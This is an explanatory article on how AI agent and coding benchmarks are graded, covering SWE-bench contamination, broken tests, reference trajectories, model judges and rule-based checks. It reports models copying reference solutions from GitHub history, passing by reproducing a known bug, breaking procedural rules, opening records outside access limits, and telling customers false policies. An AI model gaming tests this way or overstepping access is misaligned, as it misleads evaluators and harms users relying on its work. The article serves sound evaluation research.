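The 12 projects are public, so language models have probably trained on later versions of the same code, including the merged changes and their release notes. In django-14725, a task from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`. The instruction doesn't explicitly ask for it, so a model that solved the problem equally well but used another name would fail. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django might have added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1 and that hidden tests would check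 the new behavior.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. They make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. Memorization may not explain all 31, since an agent can also guess a name or work it out from similar code nearby.

To look for memorized solutions more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the exact code of the fix. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model had memorized, so the scores can't be corrected for memorization.

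Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the argument that public data makes such benchmarks invalid. Press (2026) points out that scores were near 0% at first, which suggests that models hadn't memorized the answers. This is good evidence about the early models, since they could also have trained on public code. It's weaker evidence about later models, which may remember more and are better able to write the rest of a solution around a half-remembered detail, such as a parameter's name.

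### SWE-Bench Pro: stating what the tests expect

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent both problems. To reduce memorization, they used projects whose licenses discourage companies from including the code in training data, and private code bought from startups. To reduce false rejections, they had people rewrite each issue and add a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions that the tests call. For example, one task is to get book data from Google Books, and its requirements name the new function `stage_from_google_books`. A similar requirement would have fixed the Pylint task.

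Without the additions, when GPT-5 had only the rewritten issue, its score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to tests rejecting valid solutions, but the requirements also tell the agent what to build, so some of the extra failures probably came from solutions that were actually wrong. They acknowledge that a correct solution can still fail the tests.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 random tasks that drew on analysis by Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested change. One task was to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an address.

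Another test, for a program called Flipt, required a wrong answer. Flipt's "is not one of" rule had a bug that made it behave exactly like "is one of". The number 3 isn't in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the rule should return true, but the test required false. The project later fixed the bug, but the benchmark kept the old test. An agent would therefore fail if it followed the instruction but could pass by reproducing the bug.

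OpenAI's own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, followed in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarized the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

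### How agents pass broken tasks

The best models had by then reached 80.3% on the public tasks, which is more than the share that OpenAI considered sound. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. Even if a model passed every sound task, some of its passes must have come from broken ones:

| Review | Judged broken | Not judged broken | Minimum passes on broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 200 | 531 | 56 |
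| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 |

This is possible because a broken task isn't always impossible. If the tests check too little, an incomplete solution passes. The engineers judged this fault, *low coverage*, to be the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. At least 36 of the 105 passes were therefore on tasks with a different main fault, such as overly strict tests. An agent can pass those by guessing the expected detail, finding a clue in the code or remembering the merged change.

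An agent can also look up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' saved history. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points of its score on a 731-task benchmark.

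### The makers' repairs

*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, released in October 2026, is the closest thing to a reply from the benchmark's makers. Dan and colleagues, some of whom work at Scale AI, the company behind the original, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. That is 66% of the benchmark, about twice OpenAI's figure, but the two count different things:

| Main fault | Tasks repaired or removed | Usual effect |
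|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 141 | Correct work fails |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 15 | Correct work fails |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 22 | Task is too easy |
| Tests miss part of the change | 34 | Incomplete work passes |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 247 | Correct work fails |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

The first four rows, which total 212 tasks (29%), are closest to the faults OpenAI looked for. Most of the rest involved faults in the grading software, such as scripts that ran a project's entire test suite instead of the relevant part and ran out of memory.

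In one repaired task, a program lists the applications installed on a Mac. When the program couldn't read an application's name, the agents' code reported the folder name, "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". Dan and colleagues had tried four setups on the old version, and none passed. After they added a phrase saying to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems they checked passed.

To validate a repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new instruction alone. Dan and colleagues kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This check is close to Anthropic's suggestion that experts try to pass a task themselves, and it would have caught the missing function name in Pylint unless the engineer guessed the name. But it can't show that the tests reject bad solutions. The team removed nearly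 all tasks with low coverage rather than writing new tests for them.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four, and the weakest of 11 systems scored 87.2%. These scores show that the tasks are solvable, but they leave almost no room to compare the best agents. On a separate set of 51 hard tasks, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%. Dan and colleagues chose those tasks partly because models had failed them, so the scores don't estimate success on typical work. The new rules block agents from looking up solutions, but can't stop models from remembering them.

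### Wrong code that passes

Finding false acceptances requires examining the changes that passed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example from SymPy, where creating a point crashed under a certain setting. One agent's change passed the tests but let the program accept a point with an imaginary coordinate, which should produce an error. The merged change still produces the error, but no test checks for it.

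*SWE-Proof* (2026) measured how common this is by having a model write new tests for code that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified. A new test counted only if the merged change passed it and the agent's code failed it. These tests overturned 26.8% of the passes, though some of the rejected code may have been correct, since a new test can require an arbitrary detail of the merged change.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by keeping their tests independent of details specific to the reference solution. They also write plausible but wrong solutions that pass the existing tests, then add tests to reject them. According to Aggarwal and Hu, these stronger tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that had passed from the 30 best entries on SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, an agent with a score of 75% would lose 15 points.

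Aggarwal and Hu also estimated how much overly strict tests lower scores. They had a model loosen these tests on flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Of these, 61% now passed. Counting them all as correct would raise the typical top entry by 45 tasks, or nine percentage points. This is an upper limit, because looser tests also accept more bad code. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed. So lenient tests may raise top scores more than strict tests lower them, though the two studies are too different to give a reliable net figure.

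A change that passes the tests may still not be good enough to merge. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had merged, and rejected 32% of them. After METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had bugs, while others were only badly written, which the tests don't measure. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, which a human developer normally has.

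The same maintainers found only one issue, out of 27, where the tests had rejected a valid solution. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Aggarwal and Hu's 61%, because METR didn't restrict its sample to tasks with suspicious tests, and a maintainer may reject code that would pass a loosened test.

### Screening, auditing or writing new tasks

Human screening helped, since it removed more than two thirds of the original SWE-bench tasks. But evaluators have to repeat it as agents improve, as with CORE-Bench. It's also slow. The 23 engineers who worked on SWE-Bench Pro V2 spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks flagged in the last round of audits, or about two hours per task.

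Agents can read every task at little cost and are good at deciding where people should look, but they are less reliable at deciding what to remove. The V2 engineers rejected the agents' complaints about 45 of the 200 tasks, most often that an instruction gave away the solution. In OpenAI's audit, the agent-assisted review identified low coverage as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, less than half the engineers' figure. The results also depend on what the agents have to check. Meta's automatic filter checks whether a test is relevant to a change, so it would accept Pylint's test, which is relevant but too strict.

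OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models, much as professionals did for GDPval. The developers could then write the instruction and the tests together and keep the solutions off the internet. But the tasks would no longer come from real requests, so the developers would need another way to keep them realistic. Tasks written for an evaluation can also be graded wrongly, as τ-bench's airline tasks showed. An outside engineer would still need to solve the new coding tasks from the instruction alone, and somebody would need to try wrong solutions on the tests.

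## GISAgentBench and agentevals: writing a reference trajectory and comparing runs with it

SWE-bench takes its correct results from changes developers had already made. When no such result exists, an evaluator can write a reference trajectory and run it to produce one, as τ-bench does with its database. The evaluator can also compare the agent's steps with those in the reference. GISAgentBench, a set of mapping tasks from August 2026, mainly compares results, while agentevals, a free software package, compares steps.

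### From a forum question to a list of calls

*GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from GIS Stack Exchange, a forum about geographic information systems, the software used to analyze map data. The team started with about 110,000 discussions. A keyword filter and two rounds of screening by GPT-5 mini left about 2,000 that had a clear goal, needed several steps and would still make sense with different data. They later dropped tasks that were too short or repeated another task's sequence of operations, which left 349. People mostly ask a forum about problems they are stuck on, so the score doesn't estimate how well an agent would do on everyday mapping work.

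The forum's answers are public, and a model may have memorized them. Pothuri and colleagues therefore moved each question to one of six areas, such as New York City or the Randstad in the Netherlands, and used data that did not appear in the original discussion.

Claude Fable 5, which is not among the tested models, then worked out the correct answer. It could open the data files directly and write any Python code. The tested agents can only call 128 mapping functions, so Fable 5 had to write its solution as an ordered list of calls to those functions. A program ran the list and saved the resulting file as the ground truth.

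In one task, the agent has to count the destinations within a mile of each starting point in a part of Colorado. The reference trajectory has 11 calls, which convert both sets of points to coordinates in meters, number the points, list the nearby pairs, count the pairs for each starting point, and attach the counts to the map. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed only nine calls because it found one function that both pairs and counts the points. It passed because its file matched the reference file. The average reference trajectory has 11.7 calls, and the longest has 43.

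### What the safeguards prevent

| Safeguard | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| The model that writes the references isn't tested | A model gets credit for resembling its own solution |
| The writer can use the raw data and Python | A mistake in the list of calls goes unnoticed because there is no other answer to compare it with |
| The final list uses only the agents' 128 functions | The agents have no way to complete the task |
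| A program checks the list before running it | The list contains invented functions, misspelled arguments or files that no earlier step produced |
| Repairs may not change the task | An easier task replaces one that the functions can't solve |
| A program runs the whole list | The list crashes or produces a file in the wrong format |
| Experts trace the steps by hand | The list runs without errors but calculates the wrong thing |

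Three GIS experts, all co-authors of the paper, traced every reference step by step, inspecting the intermediate files and looking at the results on a map. They found mistakes in references that had run without an error. Some calculated areas in degrees instead of meters, and others measured shapes before repairing their broken outlines. Others used a column that no earlier step had created, which filled the result with zeros or blanks. The team removed tasks whose wording turned out to be ambiguous.

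These checks can miss a misread request. Fable 5 both wrote and verified the references, so its Python answer and its list of calls could agree and both be wrong. The experts could catch the error, but reviewing a finished solution makes it easy to accept its interpretation of the request. The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro used a stronger check: someone who hadn't seen the reference solved the task from the instruction alone.

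### Scoring the file

An agent passes only if its file has the required format, columns and coordinate system, and every value is within 0.01% of the reference value (or within a millionth, for values near zero). Of the six models, each given one trial per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most tasks (32.7%) and GPT-OSS-120B the fewest (12.3%). The margin of error on the top score is about five points, so Gemini's three-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 could be chance. A separate score for how close each file came to the reference ranged from 38.0% to 66.3% across the models, so many of the failed trials were partly right.

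The grader may have wrongly failed some runs. One task asks for a point inside each San Francisco Bay neighborhood, with its coordinates in meters. The reference converts the map to meters and then places the points. DeepSeek V4 Pro placed the points first, so the same function chose different ones. Its points were also inside the neighborhoods, but the run failed with a closeness score of zero. Pothuri and colleagues call its answer "simply the wrong point", but this looks like a false rejection because the instruction would allow any interior point. The grader could instead have checked that each point was inside its neighborhood and that the reported coordinates matched the point.

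A reference trajectory produces one particular file, even when the request has thousands of correct answers. How often this matters in GISAgentBench is hard to tell. GISAgentBench attributes 190 of 1,381 wrong trials (14%) to tasks that every model failed in the same way, which it says suggests a problem with the task rather than the agent.

GISAgentBench also compares each agent's steps with the reference, but only to help diagnose failures. The comparison groups interchangeable functions, ignores calls that only read data, and calculates the share of the reference's operations that the agent performed. The six models performed 68–83% of the operations, and those that performed more of them also passed more tasks. For individual trials, however, the correlation between this share and passing was only 0.42. The measure ignores the operations' arguments, so an agent gets full credit for running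 the right operation on the wrong map.

### Four ways to match a reference

LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, publishes agentevals. The package offers four rules for comparing an agent's tool calls with a reference:

- *Strict*: the agent makes the same calls in the same order. The wording of its messages can differ.
- *Unordered*: the agent makes the same calls in any order.
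- *Subset*: the agent makes no calls that aren't in the reference, but it can leave some out.
- *Superset*: the agent makes every call in the reference, and can make others too.

By default, two tool calls match only if their arguments are identical, so a weather look-up for "san francisco" doesn't match one for "San Francisco". An example on PyPI's *AgentEvals* page adds a rule that ignores capitalization for that one tool. The evaluator can also ignore arguments altogether, but this would be risky for refunds, because a refund of $600 would then match one of $60.

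Suppose the reference for the online shop's refund task is `get_customer`, `get_order`, `get_policy`, `refund`, and consider four trials:

- **A** makes the same calls, but looks up the policy and the order before the customer.
- **B** calls only `get_order` and `refund`. It never reads the policy, but the order happens to qualify for a refund.
- **C** follows the reference and then cancels another order that the customer wanted to keep.
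- **D** calls `get_order`, `get_policy` and `refund`. It doesn't need to look up the customer, because the order record already names them.

If the shop requires the agent to read the policy before refunding, A and D are correct and B and C are not. The graders give these verdicts:

| Trial | Correct? | Strict | Unordered | Subset | Superset | Final-state check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
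| B | No | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| C | No | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| D | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |

No column gives the right result for all four runs. Unordered matching rejects D for skipping a look-up it didn't need. Subset matching accepts D, but it also accepts B, because it can't distinguish a missing call that matters from one that doesn't. The final-state check catches the cancellation in C but passes B, because reading the policy doesn't change the database. Combining subset matching with the final-state check doesn't help, because B passes both.

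The evaluator can fix this by shortening the reference to `get_policy` and `refund`. Superset matching then fails B and passes the other three, and the final-state check fails C. Superset matching ignores order, so it still wouldn't catch an agent that issued the refund before reading the policy. Google Cloud's "in-order match" would, because it requires the reference calls in the right order and allows others in between. Its "any-order match" also allows extra calls, so it is closer to LangChain's superset match than to LangChain's unordered match. C, for example, would pass the any-order match but fail the unordered one.

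### Precision and recall

A pass or a fail doesn't show how far a trial was from the reference. Google Cloud's *gcp-agent-tool-trajectory-evaluator*, a guide for coding agents, defines two measures that do:

precision = calls that match the reference / all calls the agent made

recall = calls that match the reference / all calls in the reference

A has 100% precision and 100% recall, B has 100% and 50%, C has 80% and 100%, and D has 100% and 75%. A passing standard of 100% precision and at least 75% recall would give the right verdict on all four trials.

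But this only works by luck, because an agent that called `get_customer`, `get_order` and `refund` without reading the policy would get the same scores as D. Precision has a similar weakness. C loses 20 points for cancelling an order the customer wanted, and would have lost the same 20 for a harmless extra look-up. An evaluator can use the two measures to choose which trials to read, but both give every call equal weight.

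### TRAJECT-Bench: choosing tools and filling in arguments

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models reproduce reference trajectories for 5,670 requests in ten areas, such as travel, finance and music. It has 1,228 tools. Before writing the references, the team removed duplicate tools so that each request would have fewer valid trajectories. This makes exact matching fairer, but a real agent may well have two tools that can search for flights.

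Many requests come in a direct and an indirect version. The direct version might ask for hotels sorted by review score, while the indirect one asks for hotels "with good record". These are some of the results for requests whose tool calls don't depend on one another:

| Model | Wording | Exactly the reference tools | Share of reference tools chosen | Arguments correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
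| Claude 4 | Direct | 84.6% | 85.5% | 83.9% | 90.5% |
| Claude 4 | Indirect | 44.5% | 66.8% | 79.4% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Direct | 85.1% | 85.4% | 83.5% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Indirect | 44.2% | 65.2% | 78.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | Direct | 81.7% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Indirect | 15.5% | 58.9% | 62.6% | 38.0% |

Indirect wording hurts an agent's choice of tools much more than its choice of arguments. Common mistakes included confusing two similar tools, such as the searches on Spotify and YouTube Music, and calling unnecessary tools. Scores also fell as the number of tools grew, most steeply between three and five.

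There is less evidence about order, and the results include no separate score for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose exactly the reference tools for 80.7% of the requests that need a chain of calls, each using the previous one's result. That is four percentage points lower than for direct requests with independent calls, but the two groups also differ in their tasks.

These models are from 2025. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) points out that in TRAJECT-Bench a model mainly has to predict all the calls at once, with every tool's description in the prompt. An agent can normally look at one result before choosing the next call. When He and colleagues let Claude 4 work step by step and search for tools along the way, it matched the reference on 47.2% of the indirect requests, slightly more than the 44.5% in the table.

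The last column shows that exact matching can reject correct answers. GPT-5 mini answered 38.0% of the indirect requests correctly but chose exactly the reference tools for only 15.5%. So in at least 22.5% of these trials, more than half of the ones it got right, it used a different set of tools. In some it probably took another valid route. In others it may have been lucky, since models can sometimes answer from memory after calling the wrong tool.

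### Asking a model to judge the steps

A language model can also judge a trajectory without a reference, which saves the work of writing one, and agentevals has this option. He and colleagues tried this approach with Claude 4 as the judge. They found that its average ratings closely followed the exact-match scores and concluded that the judge is an effective substitute. But averages can agree even when many individual verdicts are wrong, and an evaluator needs correct individual verdicts to find out which trials failed.

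Individual verdicts look much less reliable. Advani's judges of customer-service trials did only a little better than guessing. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which also uses τ²-bench, model judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts 98.2% of the time, but with the benchmark's grader only 56.2% of the time. Some of those disagreements may come from errors in the benchmark, which has a history of faulty references. The paper also cites a study by Mohammadi in which judges found only 45% of the defects in trajectories whose final answer was correct. A judge would be most useful on those trials, because a final-state check passes them.

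Judges of phone-operating agents can also be too lenient. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared several judging methods on 116 AndroidWorld trials, 27 of which had succeeded. SPA-Bench, an earlier method, was run with an open model from 2025 and judged 74.6% of the trials correctly. Marking every trial as a failure would have been correct for about 77%. The accuracy and F1 scores together imply that SPA-Bench passed about 30% of the failed trials. The paper's own method, which has the model describe each step separately before giving a verdict, judged 93.0% correctly. When it erred, it was mostly too strict, and it rejected about a quarter of the successful trials.

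Judges do better with narrow questions. The judge in *SkillForgeBench* (2026) used written rubrics and agreed with people on 96% of decisions. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another test of phone agents, the judge made no errors about whether the agent had tapped or swiped, but was wrong 13–16% of the time on questions such as whether the agent's summary was correct. It was too lenient 79 times and too strict 69 times, so the errors would nearly cancel in an average score.

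An evaluator can test a judge by damaging a good trajectory and checking whether the judge still prefers the original. *BabelJudge* (2026) damages trajectories in nine ways, such as cutting them short or adding useless steps. It warns that judges may favor longer trajectories and overlook wrong arguments. For the refund task, the evaluator could delete the policy look-up or change the amount from $60 to $600. Anthropic recommends comparing judges with human experts, using a separate judge for each quality, and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information.

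Developers use judges to train agents as well as to score them, so a judge's accuracy matters for both. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) collected 931 trajectories with human labels and found that training with the more accurate judges also produced better agents.

### Should the steps count at all?

Anthropic advises against checking for a fixed sequence of calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the evaluation's designers didn't foresee.

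GISAgentBench supports this. When a model passed a task without performing one of the reference's operations or an equivalent, Pothuri and colleagues stopped treating that operation as required. This happened in 156 of the 349 tasks (45%), even though a strong model had written the references and experts had reviewed them. The true share of references with at least one unnecessary operation is probably higher, since only six models attempted the tasks and they mostly failed.

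*DynSTEER* tries to avoid relying on one person's or model's route. A model plans the task in several ways, and the method keeps only the steps that appear in most of the plans, along with any order among them. But a common step isn't always necessary, so if most plans for the refund began by looking up the customer, D would still lose credit for skipping that step.

The main objection to ignoring the steps is that agents can reach the right result by luck or carelessness. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, agents broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of the 921 trials that reached every required outcome (28%). The share rose from 11% in easy settings to 45% in hard ones. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its trials, but broke a rule in 36% of those, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

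The results from customer service are more mixed. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 τ²-bench trials that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed and found violations in 48 of them (83%). However, the most common violation across all of its trials was sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which would hardly bother a customer. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found more serious problems. A model judge flagged 32 airline trials that GPT-5 had passed, and the researchers confirmed 30. In some, the agent told the customer the wrong cancellation rules or offered compensation that the policy didn't allow. These errors didn't show up in the database, but a customer who relied on the false information could lose money.

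Anthropic's position is less absolute than its advice suggests. Its refund example checks the final state and also requires calls that verify the customer's identity, process the refund and send a confirmation, but it doesn't prescribe every step between them. That seems like the right compromise for most tasks, because an evaluator can usually explain why a particular step matters but can't list every acceptable route.

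### When the path is the requirement

Some tasks require the agent to take steps in a particular order. LangChain gives the example of an agent that must look up the company's policy before it authorizes something. The shop might require the agent to look up the customer before opening an order, so that it doesn't reveal somebody else's purchases. A and D would then be wrong, even though they produced the correct refund. Order also matters for consent, because asking a patient after sharing their medical record doesn't undo the harm. In BABA-Bench, 82% of the violations involving permission were about the patient's consent.

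ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, part of Google's documentation for building agents, recommends matching tool calls for prescribed workflows like these. It also recommends matching them in regression tests, to detect when an update changes how the agent uses its tools. Such a change is a good reason to read the trajectory but not to fail the trial, since the new sequence of calls may be better.

The documentation's third use is for tasks where a small change in the order or arguments can alter the result. There is less reason to match trajectories here if the evaluator can check the result directly. In GISAgentBench, 18% of the wrong trials had the right operations in the wrong order, and the grader failed them by checking only the file.

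If the evaluator requires a particular order, the agent must be able to learn it from the instruction or the policy. Otherwise the test measures whether the agent happens to work in the same order as the person who wrote the reference.

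## DetourBench and GroundEval: rules and limits in place of one correct path

Strict matching against a reference trajectory fails agents that find another valid route, while checking only the final state passes agents that skip an important step. Skipping steps is common, according to results in *PolicyGuide* (2026), which describes a system for guiding agents through company procedures. When an ordinary agent passed trials of simulated customer service, 25.4% of its database changes at an airline and 47.6% at a shop lacked an earlier look-up required by rules based on the company's policy.

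An evaluator can instead set limits that every valid route must stay within and leave the rest to the agent. GroundEval, from June 2026, does this with rules about which evidence an agent must check and which it may not see. DetourBench, from November 2026, compares the number of actions in each trial with the fewest that could complete the task.

### ToolSandbox: milestones and minefields

Apple's *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier version of this idea. It defined *milestones*, events that must happen during a trial, and *minefields*, events that must not, for 1,032 tasks involving messages, reminders, contacts and phone settings.

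In one task, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The cellular setting changes to "on".
2. The agent searches the contacts for the recipient, before or after the first milestone.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool, after the first two.
4. The message database contains the right phone number and roughly the right text.

The agent can try to send the message, get an error, turn on the service and try again without losing credit. A program finds the moments in the trajectory that best match the milestones in a permitted order, and gives each match a value from 0 to 1:

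score = (average match with the milestones) × (1 if the agent hit no minefield, otherwise 0)

An agent that completes the first two milestones and then gives up scores 0.5.

The second milestone still requires a particular tool. If an agent found the recipient's number in an old message instead of the contacts, it could send the right text and still lose up to a quarter of the score.

Minefields mainly test whether an agent recognizes an impossible task. In one such task, the agent needs the current time but has no tool for getting it, so it must not call the tool that calculates the difference between two times. GPT-4 made up the current time, called the tool and scored 0. But an agent that rarely uses tools will also avoid minefields. Mistral-7B scored 76.8 out of 100 on the impossible tasks and 29.8 overall, whereas GPT-4o scored 42.0 and 73.0. Lu and colleagues call Mistral's high score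 on these tasks a side effect of its weakness.

They also say that writing milestones takes many rounds of revision and deep knowledge of the tools. Later methods tried to reduce this work or allow more routes. *CORE*, a 2025 framework unrelated to CORE-Bench, represents a task as a set of valid tool sequences and measures harmful calls separately. *DynSTEER* has a language model write the milestones and minefields. It found only 75.3% of the minefields in Apple's expert versions, so an agent could take about a quarter of the forbidden actions without penalty.

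### GroundEval: looking before saying no

In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) writes the rules as a *contract* that sets what the agent must check, which records it may open, and how recent they can be. For example, an agent asked what an employee could have known on March 5 may not use a report from March 12. A program drafts the contract from a recording of an agent doing the task, and a person corrects the draft. Code then compares each new trajectory with the contract, so the same trajectory always gets the same score.

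GroundEval has three types of question. One asks whether an employee could have known something at a given time, and another whether one event caused another. The third, called Silence, tests claims that something doesn't exist. Suppose a company normally writes a report after each serious customer complaint. The evaluator specifies both kinds of event, how soon the report should follow the complaint, and which identifier links the two. The program searches the company's complete event log for a complaint with no matching report. If it finds one, it stores "no report exists" as the correct answer, along with the places an agent has to check before giving that answer. An agent that looks only in the ticket system might answer correctly without enough evidence to support its answer.

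For these questions the score is

(0.3 × answer score + 0.7 × trajectory score) × (1 − v)²

where v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke the access or time rules. If half of them did, the agent loses three quarters of its score.

In one Silence task, the agent had to find out whether an employee named Jamie was involved in creating a page on March 2 in Confluence, a document system. The contract listed eleven records, including the page itself. DeepSeek V4 Pro never opened that page and concluded it didn't exist. The agent scored 0 for its answer and 0.273 for its trajectory, for an overall score of 0.191. Since 0.273 is 3/11, the agent probably opened three of the listed records, although Flynt also describes its coverage as zero.

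Flynt gave the agent's written answer to two language models, which rated it 0.90 and 0.85. This is a weak test of model judges, because they saw neither the trajectory nor the correct answer. Any grader with the correct answer would have marked this trial as a failure without looking at the trajectory. The agent's answer was also wrong in the paper's other two worked examples, so none of the three shows the problem GroundEval was built to catch, a correct answer reached improperly.

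The scoring may also favor long searches too much. Checking every place makes sense before claiming that something doesn't exist, but one record is enough to prove that it does. If the trajectory score is the share of listed records that the agent opened, an agent that went straight to Jamie's page and correctly answered "yes" would score only 0.36 (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/11). An agent that opened all eleven records and gave the wrong answer would score 0.70.

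### When a rule carries its author's opinion

In another GroundEval task, the agent has to decide whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. Under the contract, the correct answer is no, because the discussion is stored in meeting transcripts that Patty's department can't open. The agent opened transcripts anyway, found that Patty had attended a meeting with both colleagues, and answered yes. Flynt says the agent confused attending a meeting with having permission to read the transcript.

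But people who attend a meeting know what was said without reading the transcript. The agent's answer was poorly supported, because the meeting it found may not have been the design discussion. Still, under the rule, the correct answer would apparently be no even if Patty had attended the design discussion. The rule is based on one reading of the question, in which "could have known" means "could have opened the file".

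The overall results give another reason to check the rules. Flynt tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on 96 questions about a simulated company, with and without access to the company's records. With access, its average answer score fell from 0.487 to 0.359 on the 39 Silence questions and from 0.220 to 0.063 on the 27 questions about causes. The agent may have searched badly, or some stored answers may not be what a reasonable reader would conclude from the records. With so few questions of each type, chance may also have contributed.

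As a safeguard, Flynt has a person review each contract. The reviewer has to notice what is missing, because a draft covers only what happened in the recorded trial. If the agent in that trial never checked a customer's identity, the draft won't require the check. Flynt therefore recommends recording a representative set of trials instead of a single successful one.

Rules that a model writes from a policy document can also have gaps. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned τ²-bench's airline policy into 16 rules that block forbidden actions. The rules gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. The other test failed because no rule stopped an agent from paying for a flight change with a travel certificate, which the airline forbids.

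A rule can also be stricter than the policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a model that checks an agent's actions before they happen. The model blocked a valid change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" instead of just "yes". The agent passed this task in all four trials without the model and in one of four with it.

The airline rules also require actions to follow a particular order only where it matters. In one task, the reference solution upgrades a basic economy ticket and then changes the flights. When an agent tried to change the flights first, a rule blocked the request, as the policy requires.

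### Testing the rules themselves

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) checked their rules more thoroughly in *From Evidence to Action*. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases and specifies what an agent must establish before each action that changes something. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for example, the agent has to confirm the amount and check that this particular charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. Looking up another charge for the same amount doesn't count. The agent can collect the evidence in any order, but before deciding not to act, it must find out why it shouldn't.

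Before seeing the benchmark's list of required evidence, two reviewers independently worked out what evidence 120 of the cases required. They agreed 93% of the time on whether a requirement was necessary. Reviewers also examined 300 actions from real trajectories. The code had accepted 150 of these as supported by evidence and rejected the other 150. The reviewers disagreed with three of the acceptances and two of the rejections. All the reviewers belonged to the research team, so outsiders might find more errors.

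Lin and colleagues then tried valid alternatives, such as getting the same fact from another tool. The code wrongly rejected four trajectories because of a date-handling bug. After the repair, it accepted all 175 alternatives of this kind and rejected 50 trajectories with outdated evidence or evidence about the wrong item. They say that passing their technical checks doesn't by itself prove that the requirements are necessary or complete. Testing alternative routes is still a good way to find out whether a rule in effect requires one particular trajectory.

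Rules like these also show where agents go wrong. In cases that called for one action, agents acted before finishing the required investigation in 37% to 67% of the trials where they attempted an action. When agents waited until they had the evidence, nine of the ten combinations of model and harness succeeded at least 93% of the time.

### DetourBench: finding the fewest actions

Rules can establish whether a route was acceptable but not whether it was wasteful. An ordinary reference trajectory is a poor standard for measuring waste because a shorter route may exist. *DetourBench* (2026) calculates the shortest possible route, an idea borrowed from robot navigation tests, which compare a robot's path with the shortest one.

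Each of its 25 main tasks is a small, closed environment with between 16 and 62 records and actions. Opening a record can reveal others, which the agent can then open at any time without going back through earlier records. Some actions become available only after the agent has opened certain records. Every attempt to open a record or take an action counts as one step, including repeated and invalid attempts.

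To find the minimum, a program lists every situation an agent could reach with one action, then with two, and so on. A situation consists of the records the agent has opened, any credentials it has obtained, and whether the task has ended. When the program first finds a successful situation, it has already ruled out every shorter route. It then replays the route it found to confirm that it works. The hardest task required listing 13,541 situations, which took about a quarter of a second.

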